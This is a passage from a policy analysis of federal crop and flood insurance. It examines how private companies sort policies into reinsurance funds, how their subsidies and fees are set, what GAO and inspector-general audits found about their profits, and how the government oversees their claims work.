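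Suppose instead that half of the policies have a loss ratio of 70 percent every year and the other half 130 percent. If the company kept them all in the Commercial Fund, it would break even. If it moves the bad half to the Assigned Risk Fund, it gains $29.25 million on the good half and loses only $0.45 million on the bad half, for a net gain of $28.8 million. The government loses the same amount. This gain does come from sorting, but if the bad half were all in one drought-prone county, anyone with the county's claims history could sort the policies the same way.

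In *Private Crop Insurers and the Reinsurance Fund Allocation Decision* (2005), Coble, Dismukes and Glauber tested how much the companies' own judgment adds, using over two million policies for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton from 1998 to 2003. A policy was more likely to go into the Assigned Risk Fund if the farm had claimed more than its neighbors over the previous four years, if it had few years of yield records, or if the farmer had chosen a high level of coverage. So companies were looking at individual farms as well as at counties.

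They then applied a simplified version of the 1998 agreement to the results for 2001 to 2003 and compared three ways of choosing the fund:

| Method | Share of premium in Assigned Risk Fund | Companies' net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on each county's past loss ratio | 17.7% | $290.9m |
| The companies' actual choices | 18.2% | $311.3m |
| Statistical model of each policy's loss ratio | 26.5% | $320.9m |

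The companies' choices earned them about $20 million more over three years than a crude rule based on old county records would have. The difference was roughly 7 percent of their gain. A statistical model using the government's own policy records did about 3 percent better than the companies. One reason may be that the companies misjudged long-standing customers. They were less likely to assign policies that farmers had held continuously for many years, but in the statistical model those policies had higher loss ratios, other things being equal.

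Companies benefited from sorting policies carefully mainly in states where crop insurance performed poorly. In Iowa or Illinois, a company that moved a policy to the Assigned Risk Fund gave up a likely gain to avoid an unlikely loss, so it had less reason to sort carefully.

Ker and Ergün took a different approach, using 7,400 combinations of crop, county and year from 1998 to 2001 to predict whether premiums would exceed claims for each crop in each county. They fitted their models on some of the data and tested them on the rest, first without the companies' fund choices and then with them. If the companies knew something missing from the public data, adding their choices should have improved the predictions.

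The share of correct predictions rose slightly, by between 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points depending on the statistical method. For one of the three methods, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Ker and Ergün concluded that the companies had private information but that its economic value was weak. Their data combined all companies and all farms in a county, so they could have missed much of what a company knew about a particular farmer. The policy-level study, which did not have that problem, also found only a modest advantage.

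The most favorable evidence comes from Park (2018), *Screening ability of private insurers in the federal crop insurance program*. Payout rates were significantly lower in funds where companies carried more of the risk, in both good and bad crop years. Park treats this as a sign that companies screen farmers better than the government does. But companies pick the fund after accepting the farmer, and moving counties with poor records into the Assigned Risk Fund could produce much the same pattern.

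These studies used earlier versions of the agreement, which had three kinds of fund and, in many states, tighter limits on assigned risks. Sorting might be more or less valuable under the current terms. Still, the evidence suggests that the companies' large gains depend much more on the contract and on price errors visible in public records than on exceptional knowledge of farms.

### Why sorting does not make farming safer

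The company's choice of fund doesn't affect a farmer's premium or coverage, so it gives the farmer no reason to plant a hardier crop or leave a dry field unplanted. In the $100 million example, a loss ratio of 180 percent means $180 million of claims whichever fund the company chose.

Ker and Ergün describe the agreement as a trade in which the government accepts adverse selection by the companies in order to reduce moral hazard in their handling of claims. The choice of fund can weaken this safeguard against moral hazard. A company that places a policy in the Assigned Risk Fund selects against the government and also gives up most of its incentive to handle that policy's claims carefully. Claims are most likely in this fund, where the company saves least by questioning them.

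Sorting could help indirectly if the government learned from it. When companies keep moving the same kind of policy into the Assigned Risk Fund, its premium is probably too low, and raising it might lead some farmers to take fewer risks. Ker and Ergün doubted that the government used such information. At the time, the agreement set a different limit on assigned risks for each state, and policies tended to be less profitable in states with high limits. The government knew these limits, which dated from the 1980s, so accurate premium rates should already have reflected any differences in risk that the limits indicated.

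The better argument for the Assigned Risk Fund is that it lets the government require companies to accept every eligible farmer without driving those companies out of risky states.

### The administrative and operating subsidy

Federal crop premiums, unlike ordinary ones, leave out the company's running costs, as Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Crop Insurance and Private Sector Delivery* explains, so the government pays companies a separate administrative and operating subsidy. It is a percentage of premium, and a company receives it whether the year brings a gain or a loss:

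| Type of policy | Subsidy as a share of premium |
|---|---|
| Revenue policies whose coverage rises if the harvest price does | 18.5% |
| Most other policies based on a farm's own results | 21.9% |
| Most policies based on results across an area, such as a county | 12% |
| Area policies that were not widely available in 2008 | 20.1% |
| Catastrophic coverage | None, but 6% toward handling claims |

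Companies spend much of this money on agents. They can't compete on price, so they compete for the agents who bring in farmers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Crop Insurance*. The agreement limits what a company can pay agents in a state to 80 percent of the subsidies it receives there, or up to 100 percent if its underwriting gains cover the extra.

A subsidy based on premium rises with crop prices even if the companies have no more work to do. Since 2011 the agreement has therefore set a cap and a floor for the most common policies. The cap formula looks complicated, but most of it cancels out. It multiplies the total coverage sold in 2008 (*L*) by that year's ratio of premium to coverage (*P*/*L*) and ratio of subsidy to premium (*A*/*P*), which leaves the 2008 subsidy, *A*. It then applies an inflation factor and a fixed fraction:

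cap = *L* × (*P*/*L*) × (*A*/*P*) × 1.1085 × 0.615 = *A* × 1.1085 × 0.615.

The Risk Management Agency gave the Congressional Research Service a figure of about $1.986 billion for *A*, which makes the 2027 cap about $1.354 billion. The floor, calculated with 0.489 instead of 0.615, is about $1.076 billion.

If subsidies at the percentages in the table would total more than the cap, the government reduces every company's subsidy on those policies by the same proportion. For example, if they would total $2 billion, each company would receive about 68 percent of the normal amount, and the 18.5 percent rate would in effect become 12.5 percent.

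The cap excludes area policies, catastrophic coverage, livestock policies, and crops in counties for which the program had no premium rates in 2010. GAO found that the total subsidy in 2022 was $2.2 billion, about $900 million above the cap.

### What Congress added in 2025

The budget law of July 2025 increased the subsidy in three ways. The USDA Risk Management Agency first carried out the parts that helped farmers with premiums and left other changes for later guidance. The additions for companies appeared in March 2026 in the agency's *2026/2027 Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA) and 2027 Livestock Price Reinsurance Agreement (LPRA)* (2026), a memorandum that lists the revisions to both years' crop agreements. It lists no changes to the gain and loss bands.

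The first addition is a yearly inflation adjustment to the cap and floor. The inflation factor had stopped rising at 1.0509 in 2015. With the factor at 1.1085, the cap is about $70 million higher than it would be under the old one.

The second is a minimum subsidy of 17 percent of premium for specialty crops, such as fruit and vegetables. The cap had pushed subsidies for some of these policies below that level, and Congress had already provided one-time payments to make up part of the difference. The latest, set out in August 2025, gave companies up to $30 million for policies from 2022 and 2023 (Federal Register 2025). The government can't pay for the new minimum by cutting the subsidy on other crops.

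The third and most contentious addition is for states with heavy losses. When the loss ratio for all companies in a state exceeded 120 percent, the agreement already paid them an extra 1.15 percent of premium on most policies based on a farm's own results. The 2025 law added another 6 percent. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $1.275 billion over ten years, according to *The Reconciliation Farm Bill* (Coppess, 2025).

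In the $100 million example, the two payments would total $7.15 million if all the policies qualified. A company that lost $29.5 million in the Commercial Fund would recover about a quarter of that loss. A company with the same policies in the Assigned Risk Fund would have lost $1.14 million, so the payments would be more than six times its underwriting loss. The company would get nothing extra if the statewide loss ratio were exactly 120 percent, but the full amount if the ratio were slightly higher.

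The Risk Management Agency's memorandum describes the extra money as covering additional claims-handling expenses. That is plausible, because a drought that pushes claims well above premium also gives insurers many more fields to inspect. But the payment depends on premium rather than on the number of claims or the cost of examining them.

Coppess, an agricultural policy specialist at the University of Illinois, argues that the main purpose of the new money is to keep companies selling in Texas and similar states. Texas had a loss ratio of at least 120 percent in half of the years from 2015 to 2024. He estimates that companies collected nearly $100 million there from the 1.15 percent payment alone. He objects that the money encourages companies to insure cotton where heat and shrinking groundwater make it increasingly hard to grow.

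Coppess also notes that in March 2024 the Risk Management Agency ordered companies to stop terminating their contracts with agents. He thinks the companies were trying to limit their losses. If so, they had found a way around the duty to accept every farmer, since a company that can't turn down farmers in a risky area can still drop the agents who bring them in.

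## Setting the fee: what the audits found

A public insurer can base a servicing agent's pay on several things, and each gives the agent a different way to earn more. Between them, the flood and crop programs have used all five methods in the table.

| Basis of pay | Example | How the agent earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of premium | Crop insurers' administrative subsidy | Selling more policies, or larger ones |
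| Percentage of claims | Flood overhead fee before 2008 | Paying out more |
| Proxy costs, meaning what similar work costs elsewhere | Flood operating allowance | Spending less than the average |
| Actual costs | Engineers' and lawyers' bills for flood claims | Spending more, if some of the money goes to an affiliated company |
| Competitive bid | The contractor that services flood policies directly for FEMA | Winning with a low price and then spending less than that |

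The methods can overlap. The flood operating allowance combines proxy costs with a percentage of premium, so a company gains both by selling more and by spending less.

### Six flood insurers and their costs

Flood insurers' pay rose sharply after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. The WYO companies received about 39 percent of the premiums they collected in fiscal 2004 and more than two thirds in fiscal 2006. FEMA did not know how much of this was profit, so GAO tried to find out in 2009.

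GAO picked six of the roughly 90 companies. They wrote 53 percent of the premium in fiscal 2005 to 2007, paid 71 percent of the claims and received 59 percent of FEMA's expense payments. For calendar years 2005 to 2007, GAO compared FEMA's payments with the flood expenses the companies had reported to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. Some companies had subtracted FEMA's payments from their expenses before reporting them, and GAO corrected for this after talking to the companies. It then subtracted the expenses from FEMA's payments and treated the remainder as profit before tax.

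| Payment | FEMA paid | Companies' costs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions and operating expenses | $1,130.4m | $1,008.7m | $121.7m (10.8%) |
| Growth bonuses | $50.2m | Not reported separately | $50.2m |
| Claims adjusting and processing | $802.2m | $647.0m | $155.2m (19.4%) |
| **Total** | **$1,982.8m** | **$1,655.7m** | **$327.1m (16.5%)** |

FEMA's payments to companies for handling claims exceeded the companies' costs by 9.1 percent of the payments in 2005 and 74.5 percent in 2006, but fell short of costs by 24 percent in 2007. Some of this variation arose because companies did not always record an expense in the year FEMA paid for it. But the old overhead fee, set at 3.3 percent of losses, also led FEMA to overpay companies after Hurricane Katrina.

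The true excess may have been larger. One of the six companies paid more than $30 million to an affiliate in 2007, and GAO counted the whole amount as a cost because it could not tell how much of it was the affiliate's profit.

### FEMA's objections

FEMA refused to consider the companies' actual costs and profits when setting rates. It argued that the six companies in GAO's sample probably had low costs, so their expenses would understate what the others spent. That may be right, and GAO acknowledged that its sample was not representative. But FEMA paid every company at the same rates, and more than half of the money went to these six. If their costs were unusually low, the companies receiving the most money also had the best margins.

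FEMA also warned against drawing conclusions from a single year of data. GAO had used three years, and it agreed that FEMA should base its rates on several.

A better objection was that those three years included the heaviest losses in the program's history, and that in 2008 FEMA had replaced the old overhead fee with one based partly on premium. FEMA calculated that, across all WYO companies, the new fee would have cost $29 million less in fiscal 2005 and $267 million less in 2006, but $9 million more in 2007. For the six companies in the study, FEMA thought the new fee would have eliminated most or all of the $155 million excess on claims.

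Even if all of it had, the six companies would still have received $171.9 million more than their costs, or about 9 percent of the reduced payments. GAO replied that FEMA was guessing, because it did not know what the companies spent. It added that analyzing actual costs could have exposed the problem with the old fee before the hurricanes.

FEMA had a reasonable argument for using proxy costs. Competition in fire and homeowners insurance gives insurers a reason to keep expenses down, and the flood program benefits when FEMA bases the rates it pays insurers on those expenses. The argument holds only if flood policies cost about as much to run. FEMA could have checked this against the flood expenses that companies had been reporting at its request since 1997, but it doubted that the reports were accurate and that using them would lower the rates.

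FEMA was less skeptical when companies asked for more. In 2001 some of them told the agency that their flood expenses exceeded the average for other insurance, and it added 1 percent of premium to the operating allowance, or about $25 million in fiscal 2007. GAO found that the companies it reviewed would have covered their operating expenses without the addition.

### Paying for growth

In 1989, FEMA began paying companies a bonus for selling more policies. It stopped in 1991 because it could not tell whether sales had grown because of the companies' efforts or because of floods, the economy or the rule that requires many mortgage borrowers to buy flood insurance. It brought the bonus back in 1995 to offset a two-percentage-point cut in the companies' allowances.

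When GAO examined the bonus for policy growth in 2009, a company earned 0.5 percent of premium if its number of policies grew by 2 percent, rising to 2 percent of premium for growth of 5 percent. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 67 of 88 companies received a bonus and 59 received the maximum. Bonuses totaled almost $45 million that year and $9.2 million in 2008, as the economy worsened.

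The formula also favored small companies, because a company with 100 policies needs only five more to grow by 5 percent. The 22 companies that earned the top bonus in fiscal 2008 accounted for less than 3 percent of premium, and none of the nine largest earned it. One company told GAO that it received the bonus without doing any marketing, because mortgage lenders supplied all its new business. FEMA's own direct program, which only answered inquiries, would have qualified for the maximum bonus in 2006 if it had been eligible.

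FEMA revised the formula for fiscal 2013, according to GAO. A company could then earn a bonus of up to 1 percent of premium for overall growth. Meeting one of three targets multiplied this by 1.5, and meeting two or more doubled it. The targets were for sales in underserved areas, sales of "preferred risk" policies to homeowners, and sales for buildings other than homes. FEMA also stopped counting policies that a company took over from another insurer as growth. These changes made the bonus harder to earn by chance, though a flood in an underserved area could still raise a company's sales there without any marketing.

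### The attempt to pay actual costs

In the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012, Congress required FEMA's payments to companies to track their actual expenses "as closely as practicably possible". It gave FEMA until January 2013 to develop a payment method based on flood expenses and until July 2013 to issue a rule.

FEMA had done neither by September 2016. Its officials told GAO that they had begun work on the rule in late 2014 but that lawsuits over Hurricane Sandy claims had taken up staff time.

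When GAO tried to measure costs in 2016, incomplete expense reports made the job difficult. GAO chose ten companies that had received about 60 percent of WYO pay from 2008 through 2014, and compared their 2014 pay with the expenses they had reported to NAIC. At first they seemed to have made a profit of 24.9 percent. GAO then asked how they kept their accounts and found that eight of the ten had left out some costs. One company did not report adjusters' fees because it considered them FEMA's expense. Others omitted lawyers' and engineers' bills, payments to vendors or internal overhead, or recorded them on an affiliated company's books.

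GAO added the missing expenses and made some smaller corrections, which reduced the profit to 14.8 percent:

| 2014 | FEMA paid | Adjusted costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions | $332.0m | $403.9m | $71.9m loss |
| Operating expenses, including bonuses | $403.0m | $218.1m | $184.9m profit |
| Claims handling | $62.4m | $56.7m | $5.7m profit |
| Other | None | $0.7m | $0.7m loss |
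| **Total** | **$797.4m** | **$679.4m** | **$118.0m profit** |

The small profit on claims handling in 2014 suggests that the 2008 fee is about right. But that year had few flood losses, so the result does not show whether the fee would cover insurers' costs without a large profit after a major hurricane.

The commission figures are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to pay actual costs. FEMA allowed 15 percent of premium for agents' commissions, but these companies paid an average of 17.7 percent, which some attributed to stiff competition for new and existing customers. In effect, they used part of a generous operating allowance to outbid each other for business. They would have little reason to stop if FEMA reimbursed whatever they paid their agents. FEMA could reimburse only a reasonable commission, but it would then have to decide what was reasonable and would again be using a proxy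 for actual costs.

Payments to affiliates raise a similar problem. Three of the companies paid about $80 million to vendors within their own corporate groups, roughly 12 percent of the ten companies' adjusted costs. Some said these vendors charged only what the work cost or what an outside vendor would, but GAO could not determine how much of those payments was profit. Under a pure cost-reimbursement contract, a group could increase its income by raising its internal prices.

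Individual companies' profits also ranged from about 2 to 38 percent of their pay. A single rate that keeps the highest-cost company in the program will therefore overpay the lowest-cost one, while a separate rate for each company would remove much of the reward for efficiency. FEMA agreed with GAO's recommendation that it consider how companies operate, including how they pay agents and vendors, when designing the new method.

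In September 2016, FEMA officials estimated that companies writing about 80 percent of premium were now reporting their underwriting expenses adequately. These expenses, which include commissions, usually averaged about 25 percent of premium. FEMA thought it might use these companies' data to set allowances for all companies. Its commission and operating allowances for fiscal 2016 came to 30.9 percent, so the change could have saved nearly 6 cents per dollar of premium if the reported average was right. GAO's corrected figure for its ten companies in 2014 was higher, at 27.3 percent.

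FEMA still has not completed a new method, more than thirteen years after the deadline in the 2012 law. According to GAO, FEMA finished reviewing the public comments from 2019 by February 2021 and decided it had to rethink its approach. It then paid for a study of the companies' expense data, finished reviewing it in September 2023, and had set up working groups by March 2024. As of July 2025, FEMA had suspended the groups' work on companies' costs and profitability, and GAO listed its 2016 recommendation as still open.

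### Crop subsidies that follow prices

A rise in crop prices can increase a crop insurer's administrative and operating subsidy even when its work stays the same. Suppose the full premium for a farmer's revenue policy, including the government's share, is $20,000 when corn is $4 a bushel. If corn rises to $6 and the premium rate stays the same, the premium rises to $30,000. At 18.5 percent, and before any reduction under the cap, the company's subsidy rises from $3,700 to $5,550.

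The subsidy also varies far more between policies than the work is likely to. GAO examined the 1.2 million policies in force in 2022:

| Subsidy per policy | Share of policies | Total subsidy | Average per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 or less | 48% | $116.8m | About $200 |
| $10,000 or more | 2% | $759m | About $25,500 |

The 10,000 smallest policies brought in about $75,000 altogether, an average of $7.50 each, while 14 policies each paid a company more than $1 million. Two of those paid over $3 million each, one covering dairy and the other covering grazing land and hay against a lack of rain. Large policies may take more work, but it is hard to believe that either of these two took as much work as 400,000 of the smallest.

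The cap on subsidies did not apply to 97 of the 100 policies with the largest subsidies. Those 97 included 61 livestock and dairy policies, for which companies received an average of about $614,000 per policy.

A farmers' organization told GAO that this way of paying encourages companies to focus on large policies and neglect small farms. The insurers' trade association wanted to keep the percentage. It said the capped subsidy did not cover companies' actual expenses, and that a larger total could allow stronger incentives for agents to serve small farms.

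Companies' own figures support the claim of a shortfall. They reported expenses above their subsidies in 2020 and 2021, and a study by Joseph Glauber, a former USDA chief economist, found that this had been true since the mid-1990s. But nobody has to audit these reports, and agents' commissions alone used up more than 90 percent of the subsidy in those two years. Glauber also found that commissions tend to be highest in the states where insurers make the largest underwriting gains.

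That pattern suggests that much of the reported cost results from the program's profits, which companies spend competing for agents. Although commissions are a real expense for the companies, the government might not have to pay that much to get the policies sold. A higher subsidy might not close the gap either, since companies could spend the increase on still higher commissions.

### A fair return for bearing crop losses

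Crop insurers also earn underwriting gains, which raises the question of how much the government has to offer them to put their capital at risk. GAO measured a company's return by dividing its underwriting gain by the premium it retained. For example, a company that retains $500 million in premium and has an underwriting gain of $50 million has a return of 10 percent.

The agreement that took effect in 2011 had a target average return of 14.5 percent. GAO put the actual average for 2011 through 2022 at 16.8 percent and estimated that investors could have expected 10.2 percent from other investments of similar risk.

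For the 10.2 percent, GAO updated a method from a 2009 study that USDA had commissioned from Milliman, an actuarial firm. The method averages two standard estimates of what shareholders in property and casualty insurers require. One is the capital asset pricing model, which in its usual form is

*r* = *r*₀ + *β* (*m* − *r*₀).

Here *r* is the required return, *r*₀ is the interest rate on safe government debt, *m* is the expected return on the stock market, and *β* measures how strongly the insurers' shares move with the market. The other is the discounted cash flow model. In its simplest form it adds the dividend yield to expected growth:

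*r* = *D*/*P* + *g*,

where *D* is next year's dividend, *P* is the share price and *g* is the rate at which dividends grow. For 2003 through 2022, the first model gave an average of 10.3 percent and the second gave 10.1 percent.

The estimates vary by period, mainly because interest rates change. Milliman estimated 12.8 percent for 1989 through 2008, and GAO estimated 11.5 percent for 2022 alone. Both are below the 14.5 percent target.

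The 16.8 percent figure looks slightly too high. GAO lists a return of 22.1 percent for 2020, but it also reports a gain of $1.32 billion on $8.40 billion of retained premium that year, which is 15.7 percent. Correcting this lowers the average to about 16.3 percent. Dividing the total gain for all twelve years by the total retained premium, which gives more weight to years with more premium, produces an average of 15.7 percent. Both averages are still far above the market rate.

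A harder problem is that the two rates measure different things. The market rate is a return on shareholders' equity, while the companies' rate is a return on premium, because data on their equity in crop insurance are not public. The two are related by

return on equity = return on premium × (premium ÷ equity).

The Risk Management Agency had found that premium averaged 115 percent of equity from 2001 through 2008. If that still held, a 15.7 percent return on premium would be about 18 percent on equity, and GAO's comparison would understate the companies' advantage. But companies must pay their taxes and any expenses the subsidy does not cover before shareholders get anything. The Congressional Budget Office also found some evidence of unusually high profits in 2017, but warned that several such uncertainties together could conceivably bring crop insurers' returns into line with those of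 other insurers.

The gap is smaller when measured by the combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses as a percentage of premium. A figure below 100 means an underwriting profit. From 2011 through 2022 the ratio averaged 97.0 for crop insurers and 100.4 for the property and casualty industry. Crop insurers' profits also varied more from year to year, with returns ranging from a loss of 15.3 percent in the drought year of 2012 to a gain of 34.6 percent in 2016. Investors may reasonably want a higher return for that variability.

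The evidence suggests that insurers earned an excess return, but its exact size is uncertain. GAO estimated that lowering the return from 16.8 to 10.2 percent would save about $720 million a year from 2024 through 2033. Starting from 15.7 percent, the same calculation gives about $600 million.

The trade association warned that lower returns could drive companies out of some states. A farmers' organization and a policy institute told GAO that the business would still be profitable and that companies would stay. The program approved a fourteenth company in 2023, which suggests that the terms at the time were good enough to attract a new insurer, but it is weak evidence of how far the government could cut returns.

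### The law that blocks savings

A provision of the 2014 farm bill bars the government from negotiating a new agreement that reduces the companies' total expected underwriting gains or provides less in estimated administrative subsidies than the previous agreement. If a renegotiation saves money, the government has to return the savings to the companies through higher gains or subsidies.

If the Risk Management Agency saved $100 million a year by giving companies a smaller share of the gains in Iowa, it would have to return that money elsewhere in the agreement. It could still use a renegotiation to move money toward better inspections or smaller farms, but not to reduce what the government pays overall.

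GAO asked Congress in July 2017 to consider repealing the provision. A bill in that Congress would have repealed it but did not pass. GAO repeated its advice in November 2023. The 2025 budget law then increased the administrative subsidy.

The agency has some influence over companies' gains through the premium rates it sets. From 2011 through 2021, the program's loss ratio averaged 85 percent. GAO points out that rates closer to expected claims would reduce both what farmers pay and what companies gain. But the agency must also build a reasonable reserve, so it cannot treat all the premium left over after claims as excess.

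### Putting the work out to bid

The government could use competitive bidding to learn what fee a servicing agent will accept, without arguing over the agent's accounts. FEMA already buys some flood servicing this way. According to GAO, the Direct Servicing Agent has a competitively awarded contract with a mostly fixed price for each type of policy, regardless of the premium. The agent also recovers certain actual costs, such as mailing and printing. It has no reason to prefer an expensive policy to a cheap one of the same type, but it keeps more money if it spends less time on each.

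GAO set out three ways to extend bidding to the rest of the flood program in 2009, and came back to them in 2016:

| Alternative | Who would sell | Who would service policies | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with one or more insurers | The winning insurers | The same insurers | Fewer companies to oversee | Many insurers might not bid |
| Contract with one vendor | Independent agents only | The vendor | Only one company to oversee | One firm would have to cope with a major hurricane |
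| Contract with several vendors | Insurers, for a sales bonus | The vendors | Keeps insurers' agents in the program | Insurers would lose control over service to their customers |

GAO said that bidding might or might not lower the price per policy. A single long contract could also weaken later competition, because losing firms might give up their flood operations and be unable to bid next time.

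Under the third alternative, FEMA would hire the vendors itself, so it could set their prices and supervise them directly. This would change less than it seems to, because in May 2015 nine vendors already serviced about 85 percent of flood policies, mostly for insurers that had hired them. Some insurers worried that customers would still blame them for poor service by a vendor they had not chosen.

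Most insurers GAO interviewed did not want to become federal contractors. In 2009 they objected to the regulations that would apply, including labor laws, and said they had joined Write Your Own only because it was not an explicit federal contract. Most still cited the regulatory burden in 2016. They also liked the existing arrangement because it was predictable. One company thought insurers that refused to bid would be at a disadvantage, because they could no longer offer flood cover alongside their home and car insurance.

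These objections deserve some weight, but insurers that earn more than their costs under the present terms also have a reason to dislike bidding. Vendors and flood consultants, who stood to gain from the third alternative, were more open to it in 2009.

Supporters of Write Your Own could also point to the contractor that ran the program until 1983. One response to the 2009 report, quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2009), was that the failures of centralized servicing had led GAO to recommend Write Your Own. Experts told GAO that the contractor had lacked insurance experience. Its record was mixed, however, with rapid growth in its first three years.

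As a federal contractor, the Direct Servicing Agent could ask to be paid for the extra work when Congress changed the flood program in 2012 and 2014. In December 2014, FEMA added about $956,000 to the agent's contract. The WYO companies had to implement the same changes, but two of them told GAO that they had no way to ask for more money.

In 2009, FEMA officials mentioned another idea, in which FEMA would set a minimum price for each policy to cover expected claims, and companies could add whatever they liked for their own expenses. Customers could then choose a cheaper company, so competition would hold down the fee without a federal contract or an audit of costs. But the government would still bear the losses, and a company could undercut its rivals by spending less on inspections.

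## Checking the work: claims disputes and gaps in oversight

However much a public insurer pays its servicing agents, someone has to check their work. FEMA and the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation can both inspect their companies' files and penalize bad work. But FEMA has not carried out some checks and has made little use of the results of others. After Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, claims adjusters and homeowners raised concerns about how companies were handling claims.

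### FEMA's Control Plan

FEMA's rulebook for overseeing WYO companies is the Financial Control Plan. When GAO examined it in 2009, it had four main parts:

| Control | Who carries it out | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly data | Companies submit the data and FEMA's contractor evaluates them | Policies, claims and financial statements |
| Claim reinspections | Flood adjusters working for FEMA's contractor | Whether the company's adjuster got the claim right |
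| Audits | Mainly independent accountants | The company's accounts every two years, with extra audits for cause and audits by state insurance departments |
| Operational reviews every three years | FEMA staff | Underwriting, claims, marketing, litigation and customer service |

A Standards Committee of FEMA officials and insurance company representatives oversaw the companies' performance under the plan, so the industry helped to supervise itself.

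GAO compared the plan with FEMA's records for ten companies, which together wrote more than half of flood premium in fiscal 2007:

| Control | What FEMA did at the ten companies |
|---|---|
| Monthly data | Collected over 90 percent of submissions and evaluated nearly 90 percent |
| Claim reinspections | Followed the plan at the three companies that qualified |
| Two-yearly audits | Had no complete set for any company for fiscal 2000 to 2007, but collected them consistently from 2006 |
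| Audits for cause | None |
| State insurance department audits | None |
| Underwriting and claims reviews | Nearly all |
| Marketing, litigation and customer service reviews | Almost none |

FEMA had sensibly concentrated on premiums and claims, which its officials considered the most important areas, but its checks on claims were more limited than they appear in the table. A claim was eligible for reinspection only if the company had more than 400 claims from a single flood. In fiscal 2007 the ten companies had 11,998 claims, of which 1,539 were eligible. FEMA reinspected 243, or about 2 percent of all claims. At that rate, the penalty needed to make skipping the $200 inspection in the earlier example unprofitable rises from $2,000 to about $10,000. Seven of the ten companies had no reinspections, although FEMA could still look at their files in its claims reviews.

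The biennial audits lapsed partly because FEMA excused companies that said the 2005 hurricanes had overwhelmed them. FEMA waived these audits just as record sums were passing through the companies' accounts.

FEMA gave a reason for dropping each of the other three reviews. It said state insurance departments would report poor customer service, though it had not obtained any state audits of these companies. It thought the growth bonus already gave companies enough reason to market flood insurance. For litigation, it relied on its approval of payments above $5,000.

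The monthly data were the most complete control but revealed the least. FEMA regularly found errors in them, but none had gone uncorrected for longer than the six months it allowed. It also found financial inconsistencies in every submission but did not assess whether they were large enough to matter. Even perfect data can't show whether an adjuster judged the damage correctly.

Different FEMA staff and contractors kept these results in their own files, and nobody could see all the reviews of one company in one place, on paper or on a computer. GAO's counts for 15 Standards Committee meetings between October 2003 and March 2008 add up to 167 discussions of companies' monthly data and 19 of their operational reviews. The committee did not discuss the results of reinspections or audits at any of these meetings.

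### Doing the reviews without using them

FEMA agreed to improve its oversight, and several years later it asked for an outside check. FEMA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose inspector general's office (DHS OIG) audits the department's agencies. DHS OIG's *FEMA Does Not Provide Adequate Oversight* (2016) reports that FEMA was by then carrying out reinspections and reviews of claims and underwriting, and requiring the audits every two years. But the auditors found no evidence that FEMA used the results to improve the program. FEMA's managers acknowledged that they had no consistent or reliable way to spot systemic problems.

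The auditors found that several layers of review already covered most of the claims process, so they concentrated on special claims expenses, such as engineers' and lawyers' bills. Companies reported $61.3 million in these expenses on 22,158 policies for floods that occurred between October 2012 and December 2014, and the auditors examined a statistical sample of 269.

A company needed FEMA's approval if its bills for one kind of expert, such as engineers, exceeded $2,500 on a claim. Most expert expenses fell slightly below that limit, and FEMA did not require anyone to review them. FEMA also couldn't explain why it had chosen $2,500. Companies may have been avoiding review, or engineers may have been charging a flat fee, such as $2,400, for a standard inspection. But flat-fee bills gave FEMA little to check. Of the 182 sampled policies with expert expenses, 166 lacked adequate support, such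 as a record of hours worked or receipts for travel.

Some mistakes came from unclear instructions. When a company reopens a claim, it may owe the adjuster an additional fee. The auditors found 139 policies on which companies should have reported such a fee. The companies miscalculated the fee on 30 of these and failed to report it on 42, an error rate of 52 percent. Three companies reported none of the additional fees they had incurred.

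FEMA accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations and aimed to carry them out by the end of 2016. It had already begun requiring advance approval of all expert expenses in March 2015, which removed the advantage of keeping an expense below $2,500. In August 2016 FEMA also told companies that it was changing the error threshold for its underwriting reviews (Wright, 2016, *Revised Error Threshold for Underwriting Operation Reviews*, a bulletin from the official in charge of flood insurance).

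### The government's powers over crop insurers

Crop insurers do much of the checking themselves. Under the 2027 agreement, an inspector who verifies a farm's yields must examine the records behind the last three years the farmer certified for the crop. The inspector must also check that the company's own agent or adjuster followed the rules.

Yield records determine how much a farmer can claim. Suppose a policy guarantees 75 percent of a farm's average yield, and the farmer reports an average of 180 bushels of corn an acre when the true figure is 160. The guarantee is then 135 bushels an acre instead of 120. If the harvest is 110 bushels an acre, the policy pays for a shortfall of 25 bushels instead of 10. On 500 acres, with corn at $4 a bushel, the overpayment is $30,000.

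An improper payment is a payment of the wrong amount or to someone not entitled to it, whether because of fraud or an honest mistake. The agreement lists failures by companies that can lead to one, including miscalculating yields, adjusting losses badly, letting sales agents take part in adjusting claims, and not verifying the planted acreage or the cause of the loss.

The government corporation's remedies become more severe with the problem:

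| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A company submits basic policy data late | Reduce the administrative subsidy by 1 to 3 percent of premium |
| A company has not corrected a breach of the agreement | Demand correction within 45 days |
| A company's failure changes a claim or premium significantly | Make the company correct the amount, and reduce or deny its subsidies on the policy |
| The correct amount is unknown | Deny some or all of the reinsurance and subsidies, unless the company can prove the amount |
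| A company repeatedly fails to follow the rules | Take up to the entire administrative subsidy on the affected policies |
| A company commits a material breach | Suspend its right to sell and renew policies |
| The corporation terminates the agreement for cause | Charge up to 10 percent of premium on all the company's crop policies |

Under these terms, the company must repay the government corporation if it overpaid the farmer, and must pay the farmer the difference if it underpaid.

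The remedies matter most for policies in the Assigned Risk Fund, where a company bears very little of each claim. Preventing the $30,000 overpayment would save the company at most $1,350 in its share of losses. If the overpayment resulted from the company's own failure to check the yields, it could have to repay the full $30,000. Even if reviewers found only one such error in ten, the expected repayment would be $3,000, more than twice the $1,350.

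The clause on repeated failures is also useful to anyone drafting a servicing contract. In it, both sides agree in advance that the cost of poor service is hard to measure and that the subsidy is a reasonable estimate of that cost. The government therefore has to show that the failures happened, but not what they cost.

To find such failures, the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation can visit a company's offices, question its staff and examine its records. Companies must arrange the same access to their agents, adjusters and outside service firms, and all of them must keep records for at least three years after the last date for submitting data. GAO and the department's inspector general also have access. A company can appeal a finding that it owes money, but interest keeps accruing at 15 percent a year during the appeal.

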